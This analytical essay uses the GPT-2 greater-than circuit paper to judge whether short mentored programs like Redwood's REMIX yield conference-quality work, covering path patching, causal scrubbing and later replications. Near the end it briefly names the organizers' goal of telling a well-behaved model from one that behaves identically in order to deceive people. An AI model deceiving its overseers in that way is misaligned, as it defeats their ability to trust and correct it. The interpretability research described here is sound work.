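# The GPT-2 greater-than paper as evidence for short mentored interpretability programs

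## The REMIX program and the argument drawn from one paper

The Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, or REMIX, was a month-long research program in Berkeley, California. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, first ran it in the winter of 2022–23 and did not require applicants to have experience in the field. One of its projects grew into *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), a conference paper that explains how a small language model predicts years later than a given start year. Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu participated in REMIX, and Alexandre Variengien, then an intern at Redwood, supervised them. NeurIPS, one of the largest and most selective machine learning conferences, accepted the paper for its main track in 2023.

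One might infer from this record that short mentored programs, in which newcomers do research for a few weeks or months under someone more experienced, can produce work good enough for a top conference. How strongly the paper supports this inference depends on how one interprets "can produce".

The modest version of the claim is only that a short mentored program can produce a conference paper. One case is enough to show that, provided it fits the description. If the work took much longer than the program, or if the participants were not really newcomers, the paper is an example of something slightly different.

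The claim that such programs *often* produce conference papers requires a success rate that counts the unsuccessful projects too, and one success is weak evidence of that rate. Suppose a program runs 15 independent projects. If each has a 5% chance of producing a paper accepted at a selective conference, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. If each has a 20% chance, it is about 96%. The second rate is four times the first, but it makes at least one success less than twice as likely.

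Judging whether REMIX caused the paper requires an estimate of what Hanna and Liu would have produced over the same months without the program. REMIX may well have caused this particular paper, since the supervisor and much of the method came from Redwood. It may still not have increased the total number of conference papers, because capable researchers could have spent that time on another project.

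### What the project studied

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations of its internal parts. The network here was GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and the MLP then processes the information at each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running sum. Later components read from that sum, and the model computes its prediction from it at the end.

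A circuit is a small subset of these components and connections that suffices to perform a task. The immediate template for the REMIX project was a circuit in GPT-2 small that Wang, Variengien and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). It performs a task they called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". They traced most of this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Hanna and Liu's task had the same form. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model puts most of its probability on endings above 32. The circuit for this task consists of attention heads that carry the start year forward and late MLPs that favor larger numbers.

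### The program as announced

Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) invited applications on 27 October 2022 in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*. They expected to take 30 to 50 people, most of them for December, January or both. They required a stay of at least a month and preferred applicants who could come for longer. Redwood would cover housing and travel and pay participants for their time.

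Applicants did not need experience in interpretability, but they did need Python, linear algebra and some practice with numerical software, and they had to pass programming tests and an interview. Those who did not know the transformer, the type of network GPT-2 is, had to work through preparatory materials and build one themselves. The organizers were especially keen on people who had done empirical science of any kind, such as economics, biology or physics. So someone they considered a "newcomer" could already be a trained scientist and a competent programmer.

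The first week was training, with a prepared curriculum and programming in pairs:

- Monday: use Redwood's software to take a model's computation apart, for example by reading off the output of single attention heads or by intervening on them.
- Tuesday: replicate results about induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, in a small language model.
- Wednesday: investigate the same heads with causal scrubbing, Redwood's method for testing explanations.
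- Thursday: replicate some of Redwood's causal-scrubbing results on a small model that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced.
- Friday: replicate some of the indirect-object-identification results.

After that, participants would work in small groups, present their findings and critique each other's. By default, Redwood staff would direct the research, and participants didn't need to arrive with a plan. Some would come early, stay for about two months and advise the others as team leaders. Everyone would use a software library that Redwood had built for experiments on the internals of networks. The organizers thought such experiments were painful and error-prone without it. A group that chose a new behavior to study in week two would already have the tools, and would have practiced on a similar study the previous Friday.

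Nadeau and the other organizers wanted many more worked explanations of model behavior, partly to learn whether findings about one task carry over to other tasks and models, and partly to see how good the existing techniques were. They also hoped to find people to hire, and to practice running a large collaborative project in case AI safety one day needs a huge one. They did not list conference publication among their aims. Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, guessed that the research would be worth the money and probably the organizers' time, but saw strong reasons for skepticism. Shlegeris attributed the decision to go ahead partly to "more boring, capacity-building considerations" such as training people and getting experience with large projects, and also worried that the behaviors under study were unusually easy ones.

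Given the organizers' aims, a group that learned a great deal but published nothing would have been a partial success, even though it would count as a failure in any tally of conference papers.

Redwood was also losing confidence in the research by the time most participants arrived. Two of its researchers, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, discussed this period in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026. Greenblatt remembered that they were already much more pessimistic about interpretability before REMIX. Shlegeris remembered spending a week's break in the program, in about December 2022, walking around the classroom and wondering whether the field deserved so much of Redwood's effort. The October announcement is good evidence of what the organizers planned, but weaker evidence of what they did during the program.

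### Causal scrubbing and path patching

The paper shows no visible sign of causal scrubbing, which the organizers had intended to require for all serious research that participants submitted to internal review. They thought the lack of a clear standard of evidence had been a big obstacle to spreading interpretability research across many people, because a reviewer had to understand each explanation in depth before judging it. A mechanical test would let a few experienced researchers check the work of dozens of beginners.

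Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a procedure for testing an explanation of how a model works. A researcher first writes the explanation as a simple diagram of the computation the model supposedly performs, and matches each step to a part of the real model. If the explanation is right, replacing a part's value with its value on certain other inputs should not hurt performance. The replacement can come from any input that shares the feature the part supposedly represents, or from a random input if the part is supposedly irrelevant. The algorithm works backward from the output, making these swaps wherever the explanation allows them, and then measures how well the model still performs. If performance falls a long way, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

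For example, a toy model might receive three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D checks whether at least one of these conditions holds. In the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both first numbers are greater than 3, so the hypothesis allows A's value on the second input to replace its value on the first. It doesn't allow this replacement for B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. It does allow it for D, because each input meets at least one condition. The test can reject a hypothesis but cannot confirm one, as Nadeau and colleagues acknowledged.

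Hanna and colleagues never mention causal scrubbing. They report using path patching, which Wang and colleagues had introduced. The experimenter runs the model on a normal sentence but replaces the values along one chosen path inside the model with values from an altered sentence. If the prediction changes, the path contributed to it. For the greater-than task, the altered sentence has a start year ending in 01, so nearly every end year is valid. To check the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed the altered sentence to everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the original behavior remained.

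Like causal scrubbing, that check replaces the supposedly irrelevant parts of the model with values from other inputs. It leaves out causal scrubbing's swaps inside the explanation, between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. It therefore tests which parts matter, and claims about what each part represents have to rest on other experiments.

The group may have run causal scrubbing for Redwood's internal review and left it out of the paper, or Redwood may have relaxed the rule. Either way, the published result does not rest on the safeguard that was supposed to make research by a large group of beginners trustworthy. The recorded checks came from a supervisor and, later, the conference's reviewers. The paper did use Redwood's software, and it refers readers to the lab's public code library for path patching.

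### How the paper came about

Hanna and Liu, the two participants, ran the initial experiments on which the project was based, and the paper credits their work to REMIX. Hanna then developed and ran the final experiments and drafted the paper. Variengien supervised both the experiments and the writing.

Much of this fell outside the program. REMIX took place mainly in December 2022 and January 2023. The first preprint appeared on 30 April 2023 and the last revision on 2 November. The conference took place that December, about a year after the program began.

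Computing time cannot explain the gap. Hanna and colleagues report that all their final experiments ran in less than 24 hours on Nvidia's A100 graphics processor. More likely the months went into deciding which experiments to run, writing, and revising. The research also changed between versions of the paper. The revised version adds a study of how the model continues random sequences of numbers, and it replaces one of the three tests of whether the circuit works on other tasks with a new one about the prices of luxury goods. The paper took most of a year, though probably not of full-time work, and the month at REMIX produced a first set of results worth continuing.

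Variengien was an intern, which is unusually junior for a mentor, and the paper already lists a new employer, the AI safety company Conjecture. But Variengien was also the second of five authors on the indirect-object-identification paper, which came out in November 2022, just before most participants were due in Berkeley. Few people could have had more recent practice at finding a circuit in GPT-2 small by path patching, which Hanna and Liu were about to attempt.

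In the earlier paper, Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and left a closer study of the MLPs for future work. The greater-than project applied the same technique to the same model, on a task in which the MLPs do the central computation. This was a real contribution, but the project began with an existing method, a supervisor who had helped develop it, and a clear gap to fill. Beginners can accomplish much more in a month under those conditions than if they first have to invent a method. The case is therefore weaker evidence about programs in fields without an established method, or about programs that cannot offer a mentor so close to the work.

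The word "newcomer" fits least well, at least for Hanna. The revised paper cites a separate interpretability paper by Hanna from the May 2023 meeting of EACL, the European conference on computational linguistics. Conferences usually take submissions months ahead, so that research was probably under way before REMIX or alongside it. Hanna was affiliated with the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation at the University of Amsterdam, and Liu with the University of Southern California. The paper doesn't similarly indicate whether Liu had worked on interpretability before. Both met the program's own standard, which didn't require experience in the field or exclude people who had it. But the participant who did most of the work was very likely a researcher with some interpretability experience who came to Berkeley and learned a particular technique from one of its developers.

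## What the experiments on GPT-2 found

In the greater-than task, the valid endings for "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" are 33 to 99, and the invalid ones are 00 to 32. Hanna and colleagues generated thousands of these sentences from one template. They replaced "war" with one of 120 nouns for things with a duration, such as "pilgrimage", "coma" and "marriage", and varied the start year from the 1100s to the 1700s.

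Hanna and colleagues excluded start years that GPT-2 represents as a single token. GPT-2 usually splits a year like 1732 into two tokens, "17" and "32", but very common years such as 1700 have a token of their own. In normal text, the token "17" is therefore never followed by "00", so the probability GPT-2 gives to "00" is a poor guide to whether it can compare numbers. The researchers also dropped the lowest and highest remaining year in each century, so that every sentence had at least one valid and one invalid ending.

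### Two ways to score the model

The paper's main score is the probability difference: the total probability on endings above the start year minus the total probability on all other two-digit endings. The second score, cutoff sharpness, compares only the two endings on either side of the start year. If YY is the start year and p(y) is the probability of ending y, then:

- probability difference = sum of p(y) for y > YY, minus sum of p(y) for y ≤ YY
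- cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

Suppose the start year is 32 and a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Ending | 31 | 32 | 33 | 40 | 60 | Not a two-digit year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

The valid endings add up to 85% and the invalid ones to 5%, so the probability difference is 80%. The cutoff sharpness is 10% − 2% = 8%.

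The second score, cutoff sharpness, guards against a trivial solution. A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect probability difference on every sentence without using the start year, but its cutoff sharpness for a start year of 32 would be zero.

On 10,000 examples, GPT-2 averaged a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Its most likely ending was always valid. The probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because few of the wars and pilgrimages in its training data lasted longer. The probability difference doesn't capture this decline because it counts all valid endings equally, whether 33 or 99. A circuit that scores well on it therefore explains how GPT-2 avoids invalid years but may not explain how it chooses among valid ones.

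### Path patching, step by step

To find the circuit, one has to measure how much each part of the network matters, and this is awkward because every part also affects the parts after it. If an experimenter changes the output of MLP 10, the input to MLP 11 changes too. (The numbering starts at zero, so MLP 11 is in the last layer.)

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the solution with a network of two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

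output = x + f0(x) + f1(x + f0(x))

The first layer appears twice in this formula, once as a direct contribution to the output and once as part of what the second layer receives. Path patching treats the two appearances as separate paths. To measure the direct contribution alone, the experimenter puts an altered input x′ in that one place:

x + f0(x′) + f1(x + f0(x))

To measure the first layer's effect through the second, the experimenter instead computes x + f0(x) + f1(x + f0(x′)).

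With the 01 sentence as the altered input, testing the direct path from MLP 10 to the output goes like this:

1. Run GPT-2 on "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and record what each part adds to the running sum.
2. Do the same for "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17".
3. Recompute the prediction for 1732, but take MLP 10's direct contribution to the final sum from the 1701 run. MLP 11 still receives MLP 10's original output.
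4. Compare the probability difference with its value before the swap.

If MLP 10 normally makes years after the start year more likely, the swap causes it to do this for every year after 01. That includes 02 to 32, which are wrong answers for 1732, so the score falls. If MLP 10 does nothing relevant, the score hardly changes. Because the two sentences differ only in the start year, the swap mostly preserves anything else MLP 10 may compute, such as information about grammar.

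### From the output back to the start year

The search began at the output and worked backward. Using 490 examples, Hanna and colleagues patched the direct contributions of all 144 attention heads and all 12 MLPs, one at a time. The final sum consists of these contributions and the embedding of the last token. That token is "17", which contains no information about the 32, so leaving out its embedding could not cause the search to miss a direct contributor.

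The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one attention head in layer 9 had the largest direct effects. MLPs have no access to earlier tokens, so something else had to bring the start year to the end of the sentence.

Hanna and colleagues therefore patched paths that ran through each of these MLPs. MLP 11 depended mostly on the three MLPs before it. For MLP 10, they had to patch two paths together, because it affects the output both directly and through MLP 11. It turned out to depend mainly on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 depended on MLP 8 and the layer 9 head, and MLP 8 depended on six heads in layers 5 to 8. The resulting circuit has seven heads and four MLPs, or 11 of the 156 parts they searched. (Hanna and colleagues list an eighth head on their conference poster.)

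To learn what the important parts do, the paper uses the logit lens, which multiplies a part's output by the matrix GPT-2 applies at the end to turn its running sum into a score for every token. This shows which tokens the part makes more or less likely.

At the end of the sentence, the heads in the circuit attend to the start year's last two digits. Their outputs raise the score of the token for those digits more than that of any other token in the vocabulary. Hanna and colleagues interpret this as how the heads pass the start year to the MLPs. As a prediction of the end year it would be wrong, since a war that began in 1732 should end in a later year.

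MLPs 9 and 10 upweight years after the start year. MLP 11 does too, but it favors roughly the first 50, which in effect limits how long the war can last. MLP 8 works mainly through the other MLPs. Patching its direct effect on the output lowered performance by 14%, while patching its indirect effect lowered it by 39%.

The logit lens skips a normalization step that GPT-2 applies before computing its final scores, which could distort the size of each part's effect. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis by patching direct paths, which keeps the normalization, and found the same patterns at different magnitudes.

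### Does the circuit do the work?

Patching one part at a time can miss redundant parts. For example, Wang and colleagues had found backup heads in the indirect-object-identification circuit that take over only when the usual heads are knocked out. The greater-than circuit therefore had to be tested as a whole.

When Hanna and colleagues gave the true sentence only to the circuit, the probability difference was 72.7%. They report this as 89.5% of the original, though the printed figures give 89.0%. The test is demanding because most of the network receives a sentence that pushes it toward wrong answers.

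They then reversed the arrangement, giving the 01 sentence to the circuit and the true one to the rest of the network. The probability difference dropped to −36.6%, so GPT-2 now put more probability on invalid years than on valid ones. The first result is evidence that the circuit is nearly sufficient for the task, and the second is evidence that the rest of the network cannot do it alone.

The 89% figure depends on treating zero as the worst possible score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend a different baseline, the score when the whole network receives the altered input. If −36.6% roughly approximates that baseline, the circuit recovers (72.7 + 36.6) / (81.7 + 36.6), or about 92%, of the distance between the corrupted model and the intact one, so the choice of baseline makes little difference here.

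Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also warn that averages can hide errors that cancel out. Cutoff sharpness rose from 6% to 8% when only the circuit received the true sentence, a small sign that the circuit and the full model differ. The circuit leaves out other parts of GPT-2 that apparently soften the boundary between valid and invalid years. When other researchers rebuilt the circuit for *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), it scored 72% on a subset of the data where the full model scored 84%.

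The main circuit starts at the attention heads. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues extend it back to the input tokens by adding MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, which prepare the information that the later heads move. This longer circuit scored 71.5%, almost as much as the shorter one. An attention head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, and its values determine what it reads. The appendix traces the values but not the queries, which receive the true sentence in the test. Corrupting the queries and keys reduced performance by about 15%, so the longer circuit still leaves part of the mechanism for finding the start year unexplained.

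### How ten neurons approximate greater-than

The greater-than paper goes furthest beyond its template in its study of MLP 10, which has 3,072 neurons. Hanna and colleagues patched the direct effect of each neuron and found that most could be replaced with almost no change in the score. They then looked at the few that mattered most.

None of these neurons could compute greater-than by itself. A neuron has fixed output weights, so it always raises and lowers the same endings in the same proportions. The start year changes only how strongly the neuron activates, but computing greater-than requires the boundary between wrong and right endings to move with the start year.

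Several neurons can move the boundary together. For example, one neuron might add 1 to the score of every year above 30, and another might subtract 1 from the scores of years 31 to 60 and add 1 to those above 60. If the start year is 30, only the first neuron is active, and the scores of all years above 30 go up. If the start year is 60, both are active, so their effects on years 31 to 60 cancel and only the scores of years above 60 go up.

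Some of the important neurons don't follow a clean greater-than pattern on their own. The fourth most important one raises the scores of later years whatever the start year. The tenth lowers the scores of all endings when the start year is in about the last ten years of the century, where few valid answers remain. Together, the ten most important neurons produce a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one. Patching the ten as a group gave the same result as adding up their separate effects.

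Hanna and colleagues studied only MLP 10 in this detail, though they report seeing the same thing in the other MLPs. A later analysis, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, divided up the MLPs' computation differently and found features that only partly match these neurons.

### The number line that GPT-2 does not depend on

One attractive explanation of the mechanism did not hold up. Hanna and colleagues plotted GPT-2's internal representations of the sentences using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the plot, the inputs to the MLPs were arranged clockwise by start year. The outputs of a relevant attention head had the same order, while those of an irrelevant head did not. Much of the order was already present in the model's embeddings of the two-digit tokens, before any layer had processed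 them.

GPT-2's performance changed little when Hanna and colleagues removed the directions they had found. This weakens the natural interpretation that the model keeps something like a number line and compares positions on it.

They also tried a more thorough removal with the method from *LEACE* (2023), which changes a set of vectors as little as possible while removing all linear correlation with a chosen label, here the year. When the labels are known, this amounts to predicting the vectors from the labels by linear regression and subtracting the part that varies with the label. Performance was still 64.7%.

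Nonlinear information can survive this kind of erasure. For example, if numbers are spread evenly around zero, their squares depend on them but have no linear correlation with them. GPT-2 may be using the year in a similar nonlinear form. The experiments show that the visible ordering is real and that the model can do most of the task without it, but they don't show what representation the MLPs use.

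### Other prompts

The paper's last experiments test whether the circuit is specific to one sentence template. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues argue that a finding of this kind applies only to the dataset used to test it and may not carry over to others. Hanna and colleagues tried prompts that still called for a two-digit ending but differed from the original in wording or subject. The last column below gives the share of GPT-2's performance that remained when only the original circuit received the true prompt.

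| Prompt | Sensible endings | GPT-2's prediction | Performance kept by the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | Above YY | Above YY | Over 98% |
| The price of that necklace ranges from 17YY to 17 | Above YY | Above YY | 96.4% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | Above YY | Above YY | 67.8% |
| The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | Below YY | Above YY | Over 90% |
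| The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | Below YY | Above YY | Over 90% |
| 17YY is smaller than 17 | Above YY | YY itself | GPT-2 uses other parts |

The price prompt is the best evidence that the circuit does more than handle historical dates. The original circuit was clearly incomplete on the number sequence. Through further path patching, the researchers identified MLP 7 and two more attention heads, and adding these raised the figure to 82.8%. This is a reasonable result, but weaker than if the original circuit had passed unchanged, because the researchers chose the extra parts after seeing what failed on that same prompt.

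GPT-2 predicts later years even on the two prompts that call for an earlier one, and it uses the greater-than circuit to do so. Corrupting the circuit improves its answers on those prompts. The prompt "17YY is smaller than 17" requires exactly the comparison the circuit performs, but GPT-2 doesn't use the circuit there. GPT-2 also favors larger numbers when completing short random sequences, where any number would be acceptable, again because of the same circuit. The circuit seems to activate on certain familiar forms of text, whether or not the text calls for a larger number.

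Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that their model and dataset were small and the behavior simple, and that a wider range of tasks would better test how far the circuit generalizes. They also advise researchers applying the method elsewhere to choose a task that has clearly right and wrong answers and that the model can perform in a single step. Greater-than meets these conditions unusually well, which probably helps explain why newcomers could get useful first results from a month-long program. It also makes the paper weaker evidence about what newcomers could do with a behavior that is harder to score.

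The abstract on the NeurIPS proceedings page still calls the mechanism "complex but general". The final paper's abstract drops "general", which fits the results better. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorization and general arithmetic. The experiments cannot rule out that the MLPs work internally as a lookup table, with a stored set of good endings for each start year. But GPT-2 has learned more than a collection of separate sentences, because it retrieves those endings for prices and bare lists of numbers as well as for wars, though it has not learned when a larger number is the right answer.

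## How the finding fared in peer review and later research

### What acceptance by NeurIPS certifies

NeurIPS accepted 3,218 of the 12,343 papers submitted to its main track in 2023, or 26.1%, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2023). These included the greater-than paper, which Hanna and colleagues presented as a poster. Reviewers therefore judged it to be in roughly the top quarter of submissions, which is meaningful because most researchers submit only work they think has a chance. But the acceptance rate doesn't show how likely a month-long project is to produce a NeurIPS paper, because it excludes projects that were never submitted.

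Reviewers seldom rerun a paper's experiments, but they can still catch substantive mistakes. Redwood's researchers wrote a blog post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, to accompany the paper that served as the template for the greater-than project. In the comments, someone who had helped answer that paper's reviewers recalled that one of them correctly objected to the definition of the task and to how the main score averaged over examples. Testing whether GPT-2 works as Hanna and colleagues described requires further experiments, and several groups have since run some.

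### Automated searches for the same circuit

Much of the later research that mentions the greater-than circuit uses it as a benchmark. Developers of circuit-finding algorithms treat the circuit reported in the 2023 paper as the known answer and check whether their algorithms recover it. This is evidence that other researchers found the paper useful, but only weak evidence that it is correct, because when an algorithm finds a different circuit, its developers usually conclude that the algorithm made a mistake.

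Agreement is more informative, provided the algorithm did not use the known answer in its search. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues treated GPT-2 as a graph whose edges are the connections between its parts. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the backward search. It patches one edge at a time and deletes the edge if patching it makes less difference than a set threshold.

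In one run on the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so 68 edges picked at random would include about 0.6 circuit edges on average.

However, the 68 edges cover only about a quarter of the manual circuit, and ACDC's agreement with that circuit depended on the settings. Conmy and colleagues also varied the threshold and scored the overlap on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is about what random guessing achieves. ACDC scored 0.853 when it measured the effect of each deletion by the change in GPT-2's whole output distribution, but 0.461 when it used the probability difference, the measure used in the 68-edge run. Conmy and colleagues concluded that ACDC was not robust, and warned that circuits found by hand probably contain some unnecessary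 edges and miss some important ones.

The ACDC result was not an independent check. REMIX supported the project, Conmy was a coauthor of the indirect-object paper, and ACDC used the same kind of altered sentence as the original experiments. Any distortion from that choice of sentence could have affected both studies in the same way.

Two other searches provide less evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit very similar to the 2023 one, plus several heads in layers 10 and 11. These heads could be false positives or parts that Hanna and colleagues missed, and its method can't distinguish the two because it takes the 2023 circuit as ground truth. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) compares only the attention heads and leaves every MLP in place, so it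 can't test the 2023 paper's central claim that the late MLPs do the comparing.

The best confirmation comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), because it reached the same parts of the network by a different method. A transcoder replaces an MLP and is trained to reproduce its output using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. When the researchers traced a greater-than prompt through their transcoders, features in MLP 10 made large contributions, and those features received their information through head 1 in layer 9. Hanna and colleagues had singled out the same MLP and head. Across a set of prompts, the most variable MLP 10 features depended, through that head, on early features that respond to two-digit numbers.

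### Stricter tests of the circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, checked whether six published circuits have the properties of an ideal circuit. They used three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each beat the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: after the researchers knock out the circuit, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's score.
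- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Two circuits that researchers had built into small networks passed all three tests, but the greater-than and indirect-object circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges without making it a worse match for the full model.

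Some of this was predictable, because a circuit that usually scores a little lower than the full model will lose most head-to-head comparisons. The surplus edges are a more serious problem, but they may come partly from how Shi and colleagues reconstructed the circuit. They used Conmy and colleagues' setup, which sorts the parts into groups and, where two groups are linked, connects every member of one to every member of the other, including some connections that probably don't matter.

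The circuit did much better against random alternatives. It contains under 1% of GPT-2's edges, yet it matched the full model's behavior significantly better than random subnetworks with 90% of the edges. A random subnetwork of that size is still likely to lack some important connections. Knocking out the circuit also did more damage than knocking out a random one of the same size. Shi and colleagues' results therefore weaken the claim that the paper found the circuit's exact boundaries, but leave intact its main claim that these parts of GPT-2 produce most of its greater-than behavior.

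A circuit's score also depends on how the experimenter disables the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows this for the indirect-object circuit. The circuit's score changed when the researchers disabled individual connections instead of whole parts, and it fell when they substituted values from other single inputs instead of averages. The researchers who first identified the circuit might have settled on a different one if they had used a different procedure. The greater-than circuit's 89% also comes from one procedure, though these experiments don't show how much another would change it.

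Causal scrubbing, the test that REMIX's organizers had planned to require, would probably have been harder to pass. One of the indirect-object researchers later applied it to the indirect-object circuit and reported the results in the comments on the companion post. The score was how much more the model preferred the right name to the wrong one. About 50% of that gap remained in one version of the test and 22% in a more restrictive one, with very large variation between sentences. When Conmy and colleagues tested their own version of the indirect-object circuit by ordinary patching, 79% remained. The greater-than circuit might have lost a similar amount under causal scrubbing.

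### A second look inside the MLPs

Goodfire, an interpretability company, re-examined the MLPs using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of the MLP in their own layer and every later one. Its researchers trained 589,824 features on 100 million tokens of text. They traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", selected the most influential features, and measured which end years each one favored across about 100 start years.

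Many features favored larger numbers, as the neurons did, but some of the most influential ones barely depended on the start year. The top feature for start years ending in 18 mostly promoted years above 60, so it would favor 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Other features were very narrow. One contributed only for start years ending in about 06 to 14, and another only for those ending in 11. Goodfire also found a feature that favored even endings after odd start years, and one that favored multiples of five. Neither has a clear counterpart among the neurons that Hanna and colleagues described.

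The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table, a possibility the original experiments could not rule out. They make memorization somewhat more plausible as a description of what the MLPs do, but they don't overturn the original neuron-level account. Goodfire chose its features using a single prompt with the start year 11, which tends to select features that specialize in numbers near 11. Goodfire suggested that combining many prompts might give a cleaner picture, closer to the original. The transcoders also reached only 59% token accuracy, so some of the messiness may come from them rather than from GPT-2.

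### Whether the finding extends to other models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared circuits across Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from many points in training. They studied four tasks, including greater-than, and found circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Models above a certain size learned the greater-than task at about the same rate. The ability appeared just after induction heads, which continue earlier patterns, and at about the same time as successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". Individual heads were less stable. In the model with 160 million parameters, the main successor head lost its role late in training, but another head took over and performance held steady.

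The later work by Tigges and colleagues is encouraging for the general approach, but it provides little evidence about the 2023 paper's main finding. They checked in detail whether the algorithm stayed the same only for indirect object identification. For greater-than, their component analysis tracked attention heads, because researchers still understood too little about what the relevant MLPs do in general. Hanna coauthored both papers, so the later one was partly an extension of his own work.

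*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports that DistilGPT-2, a smaller network trained to imitate GPT-2, keeps 87.7% of the greater-than circuit's performance without any of the heads in layers 9 to 11. This result is hard to use as a test of the circuit Hanna and colleagues described, because the study attributes the comparison to attention heads in those layers, whereas they attributed it to MLPs.

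In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied six newer models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. All six answered explicit questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" with at least 98% accuracy. In the four Qwen models, one or two attention heads in a middle or late layer seemed to create the signal for "greater than". The right answer was clearly visible in these heads' output but not in the main patterns of their input. Strengthening or reversing the signal shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" accordingly.

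In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, unlike in Qwen, the answer was already visible before the most important heads acted, and no small set of heads stood out. Bhardia and colleagues therefore had no clear targets for path patching in these two models and used it only on Qwen. Their tools may have missed a circuit spread over many parts of the model.

These results don't contradict the GPT-2 paper, because Bhardia and colleagues did not retest GPT-2 and used explicit questions, for which GPT-2 may not use its circuit either. But the results show that models can compare numbers equally well by different means, so an explanation of GPT-2 small may not apply to a larger model.

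### The streetlight concern

Buck Shlegeris had raised a more basic worry before the program began, in the REMIX announcement by Nadeau and colleagues. He called this kind of research "streetlight interpretability", after the fallacy of searching only where the light is good, because Redwood had chosen to study behaviors that it expected to be easy to explain. He suspected that models do well on most text by using "huge piles of correlations and heuristics" instead of simple algorithms. In preliminary attempts to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was", Redwood had found a huge number of small effects. Shlegeris guessed that this was more typical than indirect object identification.

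The indirect-object researchers said openly in their companion post that they picked their task largely because it was crisp and algorithmic. They argued that such tasks require discrete steps, which are more likely to correspond to discrete parts of the network. They also pointed people who wanted to do this kind of research to REMIX, and asked readers to suggest more algorithmic tasks that GPT-2 small could do, a request that greater-than fits very well.

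There are reasonable replies. Shlegeris still found new examples useful and thought the returns might not fall off until after about ten more projects. The organizers argued that explaining particular behaviors had taught them practical skills and led them to develop causal scrubbing. They expected many of these practical lessons to carry over to more advanced systems. At the time, researchers had explained almost no interesting behaviors even in tiny models, so it made sense to start with tractable ones. GPT-2 small was also a harder test than a toy network built for one task, because it was a real language model with many other behaviors that could interfere.

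These replies justify studying easy behaviors to make progress in interpretability, but they don't show that success on an easy behavior predicts how well the same people would do on a hard one. Even greater-than turned out to be fairly messy at the level of neurons and features. In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, studying an equally well-defined task did not lead to a small set of heads.

In the long term, the organizers hoped to distinguish a model that behaves well for the right reasons from one that behaves identically in order to deceive people. That problem has no clear right answers to score against and no worked example to copy, so the GPT-2 paper's success is only slight evidence that newcomers could make progress on it in a month.

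## What program records and alumni surveys show

Hanna and Liu's group was one of many that Redwood Research hoped to support at REMIX, and Redwood does not seem to have published figures on how the others did. Its page on the program describes the aims and methods but gives no attendance figure or list of results.

The missing count matters because the success rate depends on it. Redwood Research planned for 30 to 50 participants. If that many came and worked in groups of two or three, there were between 10 projects (30 people in threes) and 25 (50 people in pairs). One main-track paper would then be a success rate of roughly 4% to 10%.

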